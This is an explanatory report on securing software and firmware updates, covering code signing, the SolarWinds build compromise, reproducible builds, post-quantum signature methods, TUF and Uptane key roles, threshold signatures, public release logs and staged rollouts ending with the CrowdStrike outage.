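CISA also warned, in an alert reproduced by Manufacturing Business Technology, that attackers can permanently damage industrial devices that don't verify their firmware. It urged operators to prioritize updates that add this check. If operators can't install such an update soon, CISA wants their emergency plans to allow for devices that no longer work. For an unstaffed substation, that means having spare controllers, current backups and someone who can get there.

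## What a code signature proves

Some of the controllers that attackers disabled at Polish wind and solar farms could have checked the signature on new firmware, but their operators had never switched the check on. The check stops people who lack the maker's private key from changing a device's software. It doesn't protect against bad software that the maker has signed, and it stops working if someone finds a mathematical way to forge signatures.

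### What a valid signature shows

When a device accepts a signature, it has confirmed that somebody used the maker's private key to sign this exact file and that the file has not changed since. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft of NIST guidance, describes the purpose of code signing as verifying the author's identity and ruling out tampering. In many companies, however, a server holds the key and signs whatever the build system passes to it, so the signature shows only that the file went through the company's signing system, not who wrote it.

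A valid signature doesn't show that the file is harmless. The Stellantis update that cut drive power in moving Jeeps presumably had a valid signature. A signature also doesn't show that the file matches the source code the developers reviewed, that a person approved the release, or that a person rather than an AI wrote the code.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the file is the latest version. Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, consider Linux computers that download updates from mirrors. These are copies of the official software collection, often run by volunteers. A hostile mirror can't forge a package, but it can keep offering an old one with known flaws or hide the existence of a new one. Their system asks several mirrors and accepts the majority answer. With 2*f* + 1 mirrors, that answer is right as long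 as no more than *f* of them are hostile. Getting an answer from official mirrors on three continents took up to 2.2 seconds.

Ozga and his co-authors assume that the people who build the software are honest, that their build process is sound and that their signing keys are safe. Most designs for signed updates need some such assumption, and the one about the build process did not hold at SolarWinds.

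### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 intruders inserted malicious code, later named Sunburst, into Orion while the company's systems were building it. SolarWinds said, according to SecurityWeek, that the intruders targeted only Orion's build system and did not modify the stored source code. A developer who reviewed that source code would have found nothing wrong.

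SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual. Krebs on Security (2020) cites the security company FireEye's finding that several compromised updates from March to May 2020 were signed with a SolarWinds certificate, the file that ties a company's name to its public key. Any customer who checked those signatures would have correctly concluded that the updates came from SolarWinds.

Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a poisoned update, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. That was about 6% of the company's customers, which The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* puts at 300,000. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the intruders went on to exploit under 100 customers, and explains that some of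 the 18,000 never installed the update and others ran it on servers without internet access.

The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, slightly more than SolarWinds did. The government's count may include organisations that the same intruders reached by other routes. On either count, the intruders exploited well under 1% of the customers who received their code.

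Most of that gap probably exists because the intruders chose to hold back, not because defences stopped them. GAO describes their main purpose as espionage, and the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Spies gain little from breaking into thousands of organisations that don't interest them, and each extra break-in makes discovery more likely. Intruders who wanted disruption would have had less reason for restraint, so the 18,000 is a better guide than the 100 to how many organisations an attacker could reach through the channel.

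The attack went unnoticed for about eight months after the first malicious updates. *SolarWinds' News Timeline* (2021), a compilation of the company's announcements, records that the intruders tested their ability to insert code in the autumn of 2019 and removed Sunburst from the build system on 4 June 2020. No check on the software itself raised an alarm. FireEye found the malicious code by investigating an intrusion in its own network, which it detected in November 2020 and traced to Orion. It then told SolarWinds, which had already dealt with two customer support cases that may have been related but had not recognised the cause.

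The signature also complicated the clean-up. SolarWinds had used the same certificate to sign other, sound products, and revoking it would have cast doubt on them too. The company therefore re-signed those products with a new certificate and reissued them. In January 2021 it announced that it would revoke the old certificate on 8 March, almost three months after the attack became public. In the meantime, antivirus programs could block the known malicious files by recognising the files themselves rather than by rejecting the signature.

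Better-prepared customers would have recovered faster, but they would probably still have installed the update. GAO's congressional testimony *Cybersecurity* (2021) notes that none of the 23 federal agencies reviewed the year before had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing risks from suppliers.

### Checking the build

The source code at SolarWinds was clean and the signature was genuine, so the useful remedies are those that check what happens in between.

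A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Two builds of the same source usually differ slightly, for example because the build system records the time of day, but developers can remove these differences. Anyone who has the source can then build it on another machine and compare the two files' fingerprints.

Comparing a clean build of Orion's source with the file SolarWinds was about to sign would very likely have caught Sunburst, because the two would not have matched. The comparison would have had to be made on a machine the intruders had not reached. Because Orion's source code was not public, only SolarWinds or an auditor it had hired could have done this.

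Reproducible builds are common in free software, where anyone can read the source. Testers can reproduce more than nine in ten packages of Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Before each release of Tor Browser and of Bitcoin's main software, several people build it separately and compare the results. The practice seems to be much rarer for the firmware in cars, meters and inverters, although there is no good public count. Makers of these devices seldom publish their source, so customers have to trust that the firmware was built from it.

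A reproducible build also doesn't protect against malicious code in the source it starts from. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many Linux systems. A trusted maintainer had put it into the official releases and signed them with a genuine key. Rebuilding the program from those releases would have reproduced the backdoor.

Companies can also have each machine that handles the software during the build sign a record of what it received and what it produced. If the developers approved source code with fingerprint A, the build machine's record should show that it started from that code and produced, for example, a file with fingerprint B. The signer should then sign only that file. Two well-known schemes for this are in-toto, which began at New York University, and SLSA, which began at Google.

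Such records can reveal a file swapped between two steps, or a release built from unapproved code. They are weaker against an intruder inside the build machine, because the machine may accurately record that it received A and produced B even though B contains something extra. Signed records alone might therefore have missed Sunburst. SLSA's stricter levels require each build to be isolated and to have no access to the signing key, which helps if the intruder has not taken over the whole platform.

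GitHub, where many developers store and build their code, has supported signed build records since 2024, and the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages began supporting them in 2023 and 2024. Most packages in those collections still had no such record in 2025. Devices rarely check these records, so the protection depends on the maker checking them before it signs an update.

The third remedy, separate build systems, means building the same software on two or more systems with different administrators and logins, then comparing the results. If an intruder tampers with the build on only one system, the results won't match. This would have caught Sunburst unless the intruders had got into every system. SolarWinds adopted the idea after the attack and in 2022 described a new process that builds its software in parallel and compares the results before release.

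Parallel building is expensive and appears to be unusual. Many companies only separate the build system from their office network, which makes a break-in harder but doesn't reveal one that has succeeded. In 2024 the US government began requiring its software suppliers to declare that they separated and protected their build systems. It dropped the general requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to each agency.

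These methods help only if the signing server will not sign a file that fails the comparison. The signing key must be usable only for files that pass, and if the company has divided the power to sign among several keys, the same must hold for them.

### How signatures can fail as mathematics

An intruder who could forge signatures would not need to get into the build system or steal a key. Whether anyone can forge them depends on how hard certain mathematical problems are.

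RSA, one of the most common signature methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. In a toy version, the maker picks two primes, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. It publishes 33 and a second number, 3, as its public key. Its private key is 7, chosen because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. To sign a file whose fingerprint is 4, the maker calculates 4⁷, which is 16,384, and divides it by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the device calculates 16³, which is 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the fingerprint, so the signature is valid.

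Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. In practice the published number often has 617 digits, and nobody has publicly shown a way to factor a properly chosen number of that size. Many newer devices use elliptic-curve signatures, which are much shorter and depend on a different mathematical problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, but nobody has built one.

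A forger who had worked out a maker's private key would leave no trace in the maker's systems, and the maker might not suspect anything until unfamiliar software turned up bearing its signature. Issuing a new key, which would fix a theft, would not help if the signing method itself were weak, because the forger could work out the new key too. The forger would still have to get the file to the devices, either through the maker's update server or by interfering with the network in between.

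Attackers have forged a code-signing certificate at least once. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its creators had exploited a weakness in MD5, an old method of calculating digital fingerprints, to forge a certificate that appeared to be Microsoft's. This allowed them to disguise Flame as a Windows update and spread it to other computers on networks it had already entered. Cryptographers had publicly demonstrated MD5's weakness in 2004, but part of Microsoft's certificate system still used it. Microsoft revoked the certificates involved within days of learning about the forgery.

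### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

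The statement names no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses make it easier to forge signatures, to read encrypted messages or both. It does exclude NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, because they are based on different mathematics. This suggests the problem is in the older public-key methods, which most devices use to check updates.

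The two companies seem to take the matter seriously, since they had expected to move their systems to post-quantum methods over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets cryptographic rules for the most sensitive US government systems, had called for a faster move. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use.

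Otto's article, which appeared three days before the joint statement, connected the NSA's warning with different work by Anthropic on lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and two of the main post-quantum standards are based on them. The joint statement says the two sets of findings are unrelated.

The lattice results describe an attack that would need a quantum computer and becomes efficient only for extremely large lattices, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. In the standards, the relevant size is 256, 512 or 1,024, which is far too small for the attack to help. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings, calls the computation needed "galactic" in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods.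 It also expects researchers to improve the attack soon.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that no products depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at this work at the best possible time, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. His point is fair for software that companies can replace, but it is less reassuring for a manufacturer that has to choose a signature scheme this year and build it permanently into a chip.

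### Devices that cannot change how they check signatures

Even Apple can't change the read-only start-up code in an iPhone it has already made, and many other devices have similar code. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, a paper about an open security chip design, notes that a chip designed today might still be in use in 5, 10 or 20 years. If its permanent code can check only elliptic-curve signatures, anyone who learns to forge them can run their own software at the start of the boot process. Updating the software that loads later doesn't help, because every later check depends on the first.

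Moody and colleagues explain that a signature check remains sound as long as the method is secure when the check takes place, so an update that a device verified properly in 2020 doesn't become suspect if somebody breaks the method in 2035. Encrypted messages lack this protection, because someone may record them now and decrypt them later. The device is still at risk if it accepts old-style signatures after the method is broken, because an attacker could then forge them. Ounsworth (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a discussion on a NIST forum, proposed calling this problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later".

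Some devices can receive a new signature-checking method through an update. The maker has to send that update before forgers can break the old method, because the device uses the old method to verify it. Once they can break it, forgers can send a replacement key of their own.

The new signatures are also larger. The table gives sizes from *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026), with a common elliptic-curve method added for comparison.

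| Method | Based on | Public key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA (P-256) | Elliptic curves | 64 | 64 | A quantum computer could break it |
| ML-DSA | Lattices | 1,312–2,592 | 2,420–4,627 | Large keys; newer mathematics |
| FN-DSA | Lattices | 897–1,793 | 666–1,280 | Needs arithmetic hardware that cheap chips may lack |
| SLH-DSA | Fingerprints (hashes) | 32–64 | 7,856–49,856 | Very large signatures; slow to sign |
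| LMS and XMSS | Fingerprints (hashes) | 32–64 | 2,500–12,000 | The signer must never reuse part of its key |

A few extra kilobytes make no difference to a car or a phone, but they matter more to a sensor whose entire firmware is only kilobytes long. A draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, discusses devices with so little memory, processing power or battery life that they have difficulty running post-quantum methods at all.

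In January 2026, D'Onghia and Lioy recommended the hash-based methods for start-up code because cryptographers have studied hash functions, which calculate fingerprints, for much longer than lattices. The lattice results have since made this advice look more sensible.

In the simplest hash-based signature, the maker generates two secret numbers for each of the 256 binary digits in a file's fingerprint, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the fingerprints of all 512 secrets. To sign the file, the maker reveals the secret from each pair that matches the file's digit. The device calculates the fingerprints of the revealed secrets and compares them with the published ones. A forger would have to work backwards from a fingerprint to its secret, which should be impractical even with a quantum computer.

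The maker can safely sign only once with a one-time key, because a second signature would reveal more of the key's secrets and let a forger combine them. LMS and XMSS join many one-time keys under a single short public key, and the maker has to keep a reliable record of which ones it has used. The maker's signing system keeps this record, not the device, which suits firmware because a maker signs a new version perhaps a few times a year, while the device may have to check signatures at every start.

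Makers that don't fully trust any one signature method can require two. Moody and colleagues describe dual signatures, where the device accepts a file only if both an old-style and a post-quantum signature are valid, so a forger would have to break both. During a long changeover, makers may let devices accept either signature so that old and new equipment can work together, but those devices are no safer than the weaker method.

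From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. For the rest of the federal government, Otto gives a deadline of 2030, brought forward from 2035, while *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031. NIST's final guidance, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), supports an executive order that requires agencies to switch their most sensitive systems first.

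Both deadlines are ambitious. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and according to the 2024 draft, new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to reach full use. The deadlines also don't bind a bus operator in Copenhagen or an electricity supplier in Leeds. Some of Movia's bus contracts run until 2041, so buses ordered now could still be receiving updates long after the American changeover is due to finish.

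The options are limited for equipment already in use. In a release reproduced in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, the NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". It tells operators to list the equipment that depends on vulnerable methods and plan to replace hardware where necessary. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports that the warning also covers some equipment on sale today. A buyer can avoid the problem by asking, before signing the contract, which signature methods the permanent start-up code accepts.

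## Dividing the power to sign

A buyer who has chosen a sound signature method may still depend on a single signing key. Anyone who steals that key, or gains use of it, can sign software for the whole fleet. Makers can limit the damage by giving different keys different jobs and having devices accept only software signed by several keys.

Two break-ins in August 2008 showed the weakness of relying on one key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes one in which an intruder got into the server that signed software for Fedora, a widely used version of Linux. Staff typed the signing key's passphrase on that server, so the intruder might have captured it. Fedora sent its users a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, but anyone who had stolen the old key could have sent a replacement the same way.

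An intruder at Red Hat, the company that sponsors Fedora, managed to get signatures on malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed that the key had never left the special hardware that held it, but users' computers still had no secure way to learn that they should reject the signed files. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key.

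### The four roles in TUF

Samuel and his co-authors designed The Update Framework (TUF) so that an update system could survive the loss of some of its keys. TUF is a published design that makers can build into their own update systems. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

The root role signs the list of keys that devices should accept for every role, including root. Devices leave the factory with the root role's public keys installed. The targets role signs a list of the genuine files, with their sizes and fingerprints. This list may be split, for example into one list per supplier, so the snapshot role signs a record of which versions of the lists belong together. Every day or so, the timestamp role signs a new short statement identifying the newest snapshot.

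A heating controller looking for an update works through these files in turn. It downloads the timestamp statement, which contains the fingerprint of the newest snapshot. If the snapshot has changed, the controller downloads it, and the snapshot identifies the current targets list. That list contains the fingerprint of the new firmware, and the controller accepts the firmware only if its fingerprint matches. At every step, the controller also checks that enough of the right keys have signed the file, that the file has not expired, and that it is no older than the last one the controller accepted.

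Because the timestamp statement needs renewing so often, a server usually signs it automatically with an online key, meaning one on a networked machine. A remote intruder, whether a person or an AI, can't directly reach an offline key, which is kept on equipment with no network connection, and would have to trick the people who use it. According to TUF's *Roles and metadata*, one reason for keeping the timestamp and snapshot roles separate is that a single key for both would have to be online.

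The table shows what an intruder could do with enough keys for one role, assuming the intruder can also answer devices' update requests, for instance by controlling the update server.

| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong | What an intruder could do with this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that devices accept for each role | Offline | Appoint new keys for every role and send malicious software |
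| Targets | The fingerprints of genuine files | Offline | Nothing immediately, because devices also need a matching snapshot and timestamp |
| Snapshot | Which lists belong together | Offline if possible | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is newest | Online | Hide new updates for a while, but not change any software |

Hiding updates can do harm if it leaves a known flaw unpatched. The intruder can't hide them indefinitely, though, because it can't renew the files that the other roles sign, and devices notice when those files expire. An intruder with both the timestamp and snapshot keys could also combine lists that were never meant to go together. Sending malicious software takes the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys, or the root keys.

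Requiring keys from three roles gives less protection if one server holds the keys for two of them. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that some projects may automate the snapshot role as well as the timestamp role and store both keys less securely. An intruder who controls a server holding both needs only the targets keys, so security depends mostly on keeping those offline. TUF's specification therefore forbids online keys for any role that devices ultimately trust to approve the files they install.

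If an intruder steals the targets, snapshot or timestamp keys, the maker can use the root keys to sign a new list of keys that leaves out the stolen ones. This solves Fedora's problem, because the replacement doesn't rely on the possibly stolen key. No higher keys exist to replace the root keys in the same way. If an intruder has enough of them, TUF's specification advises makers to assume that the affected machines are already compromised, and it describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible". Recovering a fleet of meters might mean sending technicians to every house.

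The targets role can also pass part of its authority to others. Samuel and his co-authors tried this with the Python Package Index, a public collection that then held more than 8,000 pieces of software by different developers. Each developer's key could sign only that developer's own packages, so stealing one would not have helped an intruder replace anyone else's. This made the snapshot file larger, about 460 kilobytes after compression, which is easy for a laptop to handle but too much for many small sensors.

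### Uptane's two repositories

A car contains dozens of control units from different suppliers, and a new version of the braking software may be genuine but incompatible with the other software in a particular car. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) adapted TUF to deal with this. Uptane now uses two repositories, or collections of signed files. The image repository lists the genuine software for every control unit, and the director repository lists what a particular car should install.

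Each control unit first signs a report of the software it is running, and the car sends these reports to the director. An automated system looks up the car, works out which new versions will function together, and signs instructions for that car alone. The instructions identify each control unit by its serial number, so nobody can reuse them for a different car. The car's main control unit, called the primary, then fetches the software and rejects anything that doesn't match the fingerprints in both repositories.

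The director has to sign new instructions whenever a car asks for them, so the keys it uses for this are online. The most important keys for the image repository can stay offline, because the list of genuine software changes much less often. Suppliers may sign their own software for the image repository, in which case a seat supplier's key can sign software for seats but not for brakes.

An intruder who took over the director could therefore choose only from genuine software. The intruder might still pick versions that don't work together, which could leave cars unable to drive. In Kuppusamy and colleagues' design, control units by default refuse versions older than the ones they already run, so the intruder could not bring back old flaws. Under Uptane, the director may remain a single point of control over a carmaker's fleet, but whoever held it could disrupt cars rather than run new software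 on them.

This protection is weaker for control units that are too slow, or have too little memory, to check everything. Uptane lets these units check only the director's instructions and rely on the primary to compare them with the image repository. According to Uptane's guidance, somebody with the director's key for signing instructions could make such a unit install malicious software. They would also need a way to send messages on the car's internal network, which makes attacking a whole fleet much harder. These units also have no fully secure way to stop trusting a stolen key.

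Asokan and his co-authors, who proposed a rival design for small devices, object that neither TUF nor Uptane can verify whether a device has properly installed an update. Uptane's signed reports partly answer this objection, but a unit that was already running malicious software might sign a false report.

### Formal analyses of vehicle updates

Researchers can look for mistakes in a design like Uptane by describing it mathematically and having a program search for sequences of messages that would break its rules. In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) tested eight rules, each in nine situations. One rule was that a control unit never accepts software written by an attacker. One situation had no attacker, and in others the attacker had stolen various keys or broken into the supply chain.

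Their search found all five already known weaknesses and six new ones. The new weaknesses could let an attacker keep updates from a vehicle or make it install the wrong ones. The organisation that maintains the Uptane standard confirmed the findings. By the time the paper appeared, it had fixed two of the weaknesses in version 2.1 and was working on others. At least one problem arose because two passages in Uptane's documents gave conflicting advice about what a control unit should do when a check fails.

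Lorch and colleagues found eleven weaknesses in Uptane, but they concentrated on the control units that check only the director's instructions, which Uptane already described as less secure. None of the weaknesses required the image repository's offline keys, so an attacker might do some harm without them, and the analysis gives no reason to doubt the comparison between the two repositories in control units that make it.

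The method was also quick enough to repeat whenever the standard changes. When the program could prove that a rule held, it took less than eight minutes on average, on an ordinary laptop. Ioana Boureanu's 2023 analysis needed powerful servers, and some of its proofs ran for more than 20 hours or never finished. Lorch's program also failed to finish in some cases. It found no attack in 20 combinations of rule and situation, but it could prove only 14 of them free of attacks.

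A proof about the design doesn't cover the software a carmaker builds from it. In *A Formal Framework for Security Testing of Automotive Over-The-Air Update Systems*, Kirk, Nguyen and colleagues turned a mathematical model of Uptane into tests and ran them on a working version. The defences generally held, but some attacks became possible when the software left out checks that the design calls for, such as the check on expiry dates. When Lorch's team examined Automotive Grade Linux, which several large carmakers use, its version of Uptane lacked some of the core checks.

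In *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates*, Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that UniSUF, a different design developed by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo, meets its requirements. Using the program ProVerif, they showed that an attacker who controls all communication between the system's parts can't read the secret keys, alter the software or bring back an old version. They argued by hand, rather than with a program, that every update eventually finishes.

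These results are useful evidence that UniSUF resists an attacker on the network. They are much weaker evidence that it resists an attacker with a stolen key, because Hagen and colleagues assume that the root certificate, on which every other certificate depends, is trustworthy. One of these researchers also helped design UniSUF, so an independent analysis would be welcome.

### Three keys out of five

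Both TUF and Uptane allow a threshold signature rule, under which a device accepts a file only if it has valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* separate keys. Samuel and colleagues recommend such a rule for the root and targets roles even in small projects, which might use two keys and require both.

Suppose a maker has five keys and requires three signatures. Suppose also that an intruder has a 5% chance of getting each key, and that getting one key makes it no easier to get another. There are 10 ways to choose three keys out of five, 5 ways to choose four, and 1 way to choose all five. The chance that the intruder gets at least three is

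10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. With only one key, the chance would have been 5%, so the rule makes the maker about 43 times safer.

Now add a 1% chance of a single event that exposes all five keys at once, such as a flaw in the hardware that stores every one of them. The total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1%. The shared cause has made a takeover nearly ten times as likely, and it accounts for about nine tenths of the remaining risk. The percentages are invented, and Samuel and his co-authors note that nobody can measure such risks precisely. But the same thing happens with any plausible figures, because a threshold makes independent thefts so unlikely that even a rare shared cause outweighs them.

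A maker can also lose keys, perhaps because a storage device breaks or an employee leaves suddenly. The last column of the table assumes that each key has a 5% chance of becoming unusable, again independently.

| Signatures required | Intruder gets enough keys | Same, with a 1% shared cause | Maker can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 9.75% |
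| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% | 22.6% |

Once the shared cause is included, requiring all five signatures is barely safer than requiring three, although it looks by far the safest choice if the thefts are independent. It also leaves the maker with a more than one-in-five chance of being unable to send any updates, including security fixes. Adding keys doesn't help much either. Requiring five signatures out of nine would reduce the total risk of a takeover from 1.11% to about 1.00%, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce it to about 0.6%.

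Makers should therefore put most of their effort into keeping the keys separate. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably store several of them together, where they offer no more security than a single key. They also recommend creating the keys with different software and different signature methods, in case one turns out to be flawed. The weaknesses in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make that advice more pressing, because if a signature method becomes forgeable, every key that uses it fails at once.

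The servers may share a weakness too. In *ScalOTA*, Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo (2023) describe an update system, modelled partly on Uptane, that would deliver software to electric cars while they charge. They assume that an attacker may compromise either the server that directs updates or the one that stores the software, but not both at the same time. That may be reasonable if different companies run the two servers, but it is much less so if the same administrators manage both with the same logins.

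The hardest shared cause of failure to remove is the file itself. Five honest people with well-protected keys will all sign a malicious update if the build system gives each of them the same compromised file, and the SolarWinds intruders inserted their code during the build. The TUF and Uptane papers both treat build security as out of scope. A threshold rule would help only if the signers checked the file in different ways, for example by comparing separate builds. If all five relied on the same AI system to review each release, they would probably all miss whatever it missed.

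Thresholds also mean more work for the device, which has to receive and check every signature. Three signatures made with ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum methods, take up roughly 7 to 14 kilobytes. A threshold applies only to what the keys sign, so it does not restrict an administrator who sends a command to wipe or disconnect devices. The comparable safeguard for those commands is a second person's approval.

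### Public release logs

Threshold rules do not help if the keyholders agree to sign something they shouldn't, or if a court orders them to. If Apple had secretly signed the software the FBI wanted for one iPhone in 2016, owners of other iPhones would have had no easy way to find out. A public release log makes this kind of secrecy much harder.

The maker adds the fingerprint of every release to a public log that nobody can alter undetected. The log combines neighbouring fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until only one remains. Changing or deleting any earlier entry would change this final fingerprint. A device can check that a release is in a log of a million entries using only about 20 fingerprints, because doubling 1 twenty times gives slightly more than a million.

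A dishonest operator could still show the real log to most people and a false one to a chosen victim. Some logs therefore use witnesses, independent organisations that sign the final fingerprint after checking that entries have only been added to the log since their last check. A device can require signatures from several witnesses, which is another threshold rule.

If devices refuse software that isn't in the log, anyone who wants to send a special version to a single phone has to publish its fingerprint first. The maker's staff might then notice a release they never made, and outsiders might ask why an entry matches no version they can download. This could expose either a thief using the maker's key or a maker acting in secret.

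A log does not block a bad update by itself. An intruder who controls the release process can log a malicious file, and devices will accept it if the signature is valid. The log contains only the file's fingerprint, which does not show what the file does. The poisoned SolarWinds update would have looked like an ordinary release because all customers received the same one. A log would have helped investigators establish which versions SolarWinds had published, but not find the malicious code.

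Only a few organisations run such logs in 2026. Google has run one for packages in the Go programming language since 2019, and Go's standard tools check new packages against it by default. Google also publishes a log of operating system versions for its Pixel phones, which it introduced for owners and researchers to check themselves, not as a condition for installing an update. Sigstore, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, runs a public log, Rekor, which includes many of the signed build records for JavaScript and Python packages. Sigstore protects its root keys with TUF and requires signatures from three of five keyholders. The Swedish company Glasklar Teknik runs a log based on Sigsum, a design that relies on witnesses.

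Apple's log covers the software on the servers that handle some of the iPhone's AI requests. An iPhone sends a request to a server only if the log includes that server's software. This is much stronger than relying on people to check a log by hand, but it doesn't cover updates to the phone itself.

There seems to be no comparable public log for the firmware in cars, electricity meters or solar inverters. Makers could create one without revealing their source code, since the code can't be recovered from a fingerprint. Even if devices never checked the log, a bus operator could use it to compare the software on its buses with what the maker had published, provided the operator could read the installed version.

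A log can prevent harm only if somebody is watching it and has time to act. If a device installs an update seconds after it is logged, the log can only help people work out afterwards what went wrong. A maker could have devices wait until an update has been in the log for a day, although this would also delay urgent security fixes.

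## Releasing updates in stages

Waiting a day before installing an update gives people time to inspect it, but some faults appear only when the software runs on real devices. Many makers therefore use a staged rollout, releasing an update to a small share of a fleet first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.

### How a staged rollout works

Device makers often send an update to their own staff's devices first, then to a small group of customers' devices called a canary group. CISA (2024) recommends both steps in a guide it wrote with the FBI and Australia's cybersecurity agency.

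The maker then waits while the devices send back health data, such as how often they crash or how much battery they use. A device that can't start can't report a problem, so the maker also has to look for devices that have stopped reporting.

The maker needs a rule for when to stop a rollout. CISA advises makers to set acceptable error rates in writing beforehand and suggests halting the rollout automatically, since automated monitoring can react faster than staff. A written limit also makes it harder for a manager with a deadline to explain away a few crashes.

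Finally, the maker needs a way to restore the previous version. Many devices keep a copy in storage, but the check that rejects old versions may block that copy too. The maker may then have to sign the old software again under a new version number.

The choice of the first group matters as much as its size. Suppose an update breaks only one device model, which makes up 2% of a fleet. A random group of 10,000 devices would include about 200 of that model, but a group from one city or one office might include none. David Weston, who leads operating system security at Microsoft, describes staged groups in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* as a guard against "false assumptions" about location and hardware.

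### A faulty update in a fleet of one million

Suppose a maker releases an update to 1% of a million devices, then to 10%, 50% and 100%, with 24 hours between stages. Each device that receives the update installs it as soon as it can and eventually stops working. The maker halts the rollout at the first sign of trouble, so the damage depends on how long the fault takes to show.

| Time from installation until the fault shows | Stage reached by then | Devices that have the update |
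|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1% | 10,000 |
| 36 hours | 10% | 100,000 |
| 60 hours | 50% | 500,000 |
| 4 days | 100% | 1,000,000 |

If a fault in an update appears within an hour, releasing the update in stages keeps it from reaching 99% of the fleet. If the fault appears only after the first two stages have passed without trouble, half the fleet already has the update, and a fault that takes four days to appear reaches every device.

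In the 60-hour case, only the first 10,000 devices have failed when the maker learns of the problem. Another 90,000 have a day left before they fail, and 400,000 have two days. If the maker can return those 490,000 to the previous version in time, it loses no more devices than with the one-hour fault. If it can't, stopping the rollout saves only the half of the fleet that had not yet received the update.

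Longer waits would catch slower faults. With a week between stages, the 60-hour fault would hit only the first 10,000 devices, but half the fleet would wait three weeks for every update.

### The CrowdStrike failure

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed their Windows computers. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the file affected about 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

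CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs a program called the sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. In 2024 the sensor received two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, called Rapid Response Content, was small files that specified which behaviour the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these files as configuration data rather than code. CrowdStrike sent them out quickly and without stages to keep up with new attacks, and customers could not delay them.

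The faulty file was one of these. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule that was defined with 21 inputs, although the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read an input that did not exist. Because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

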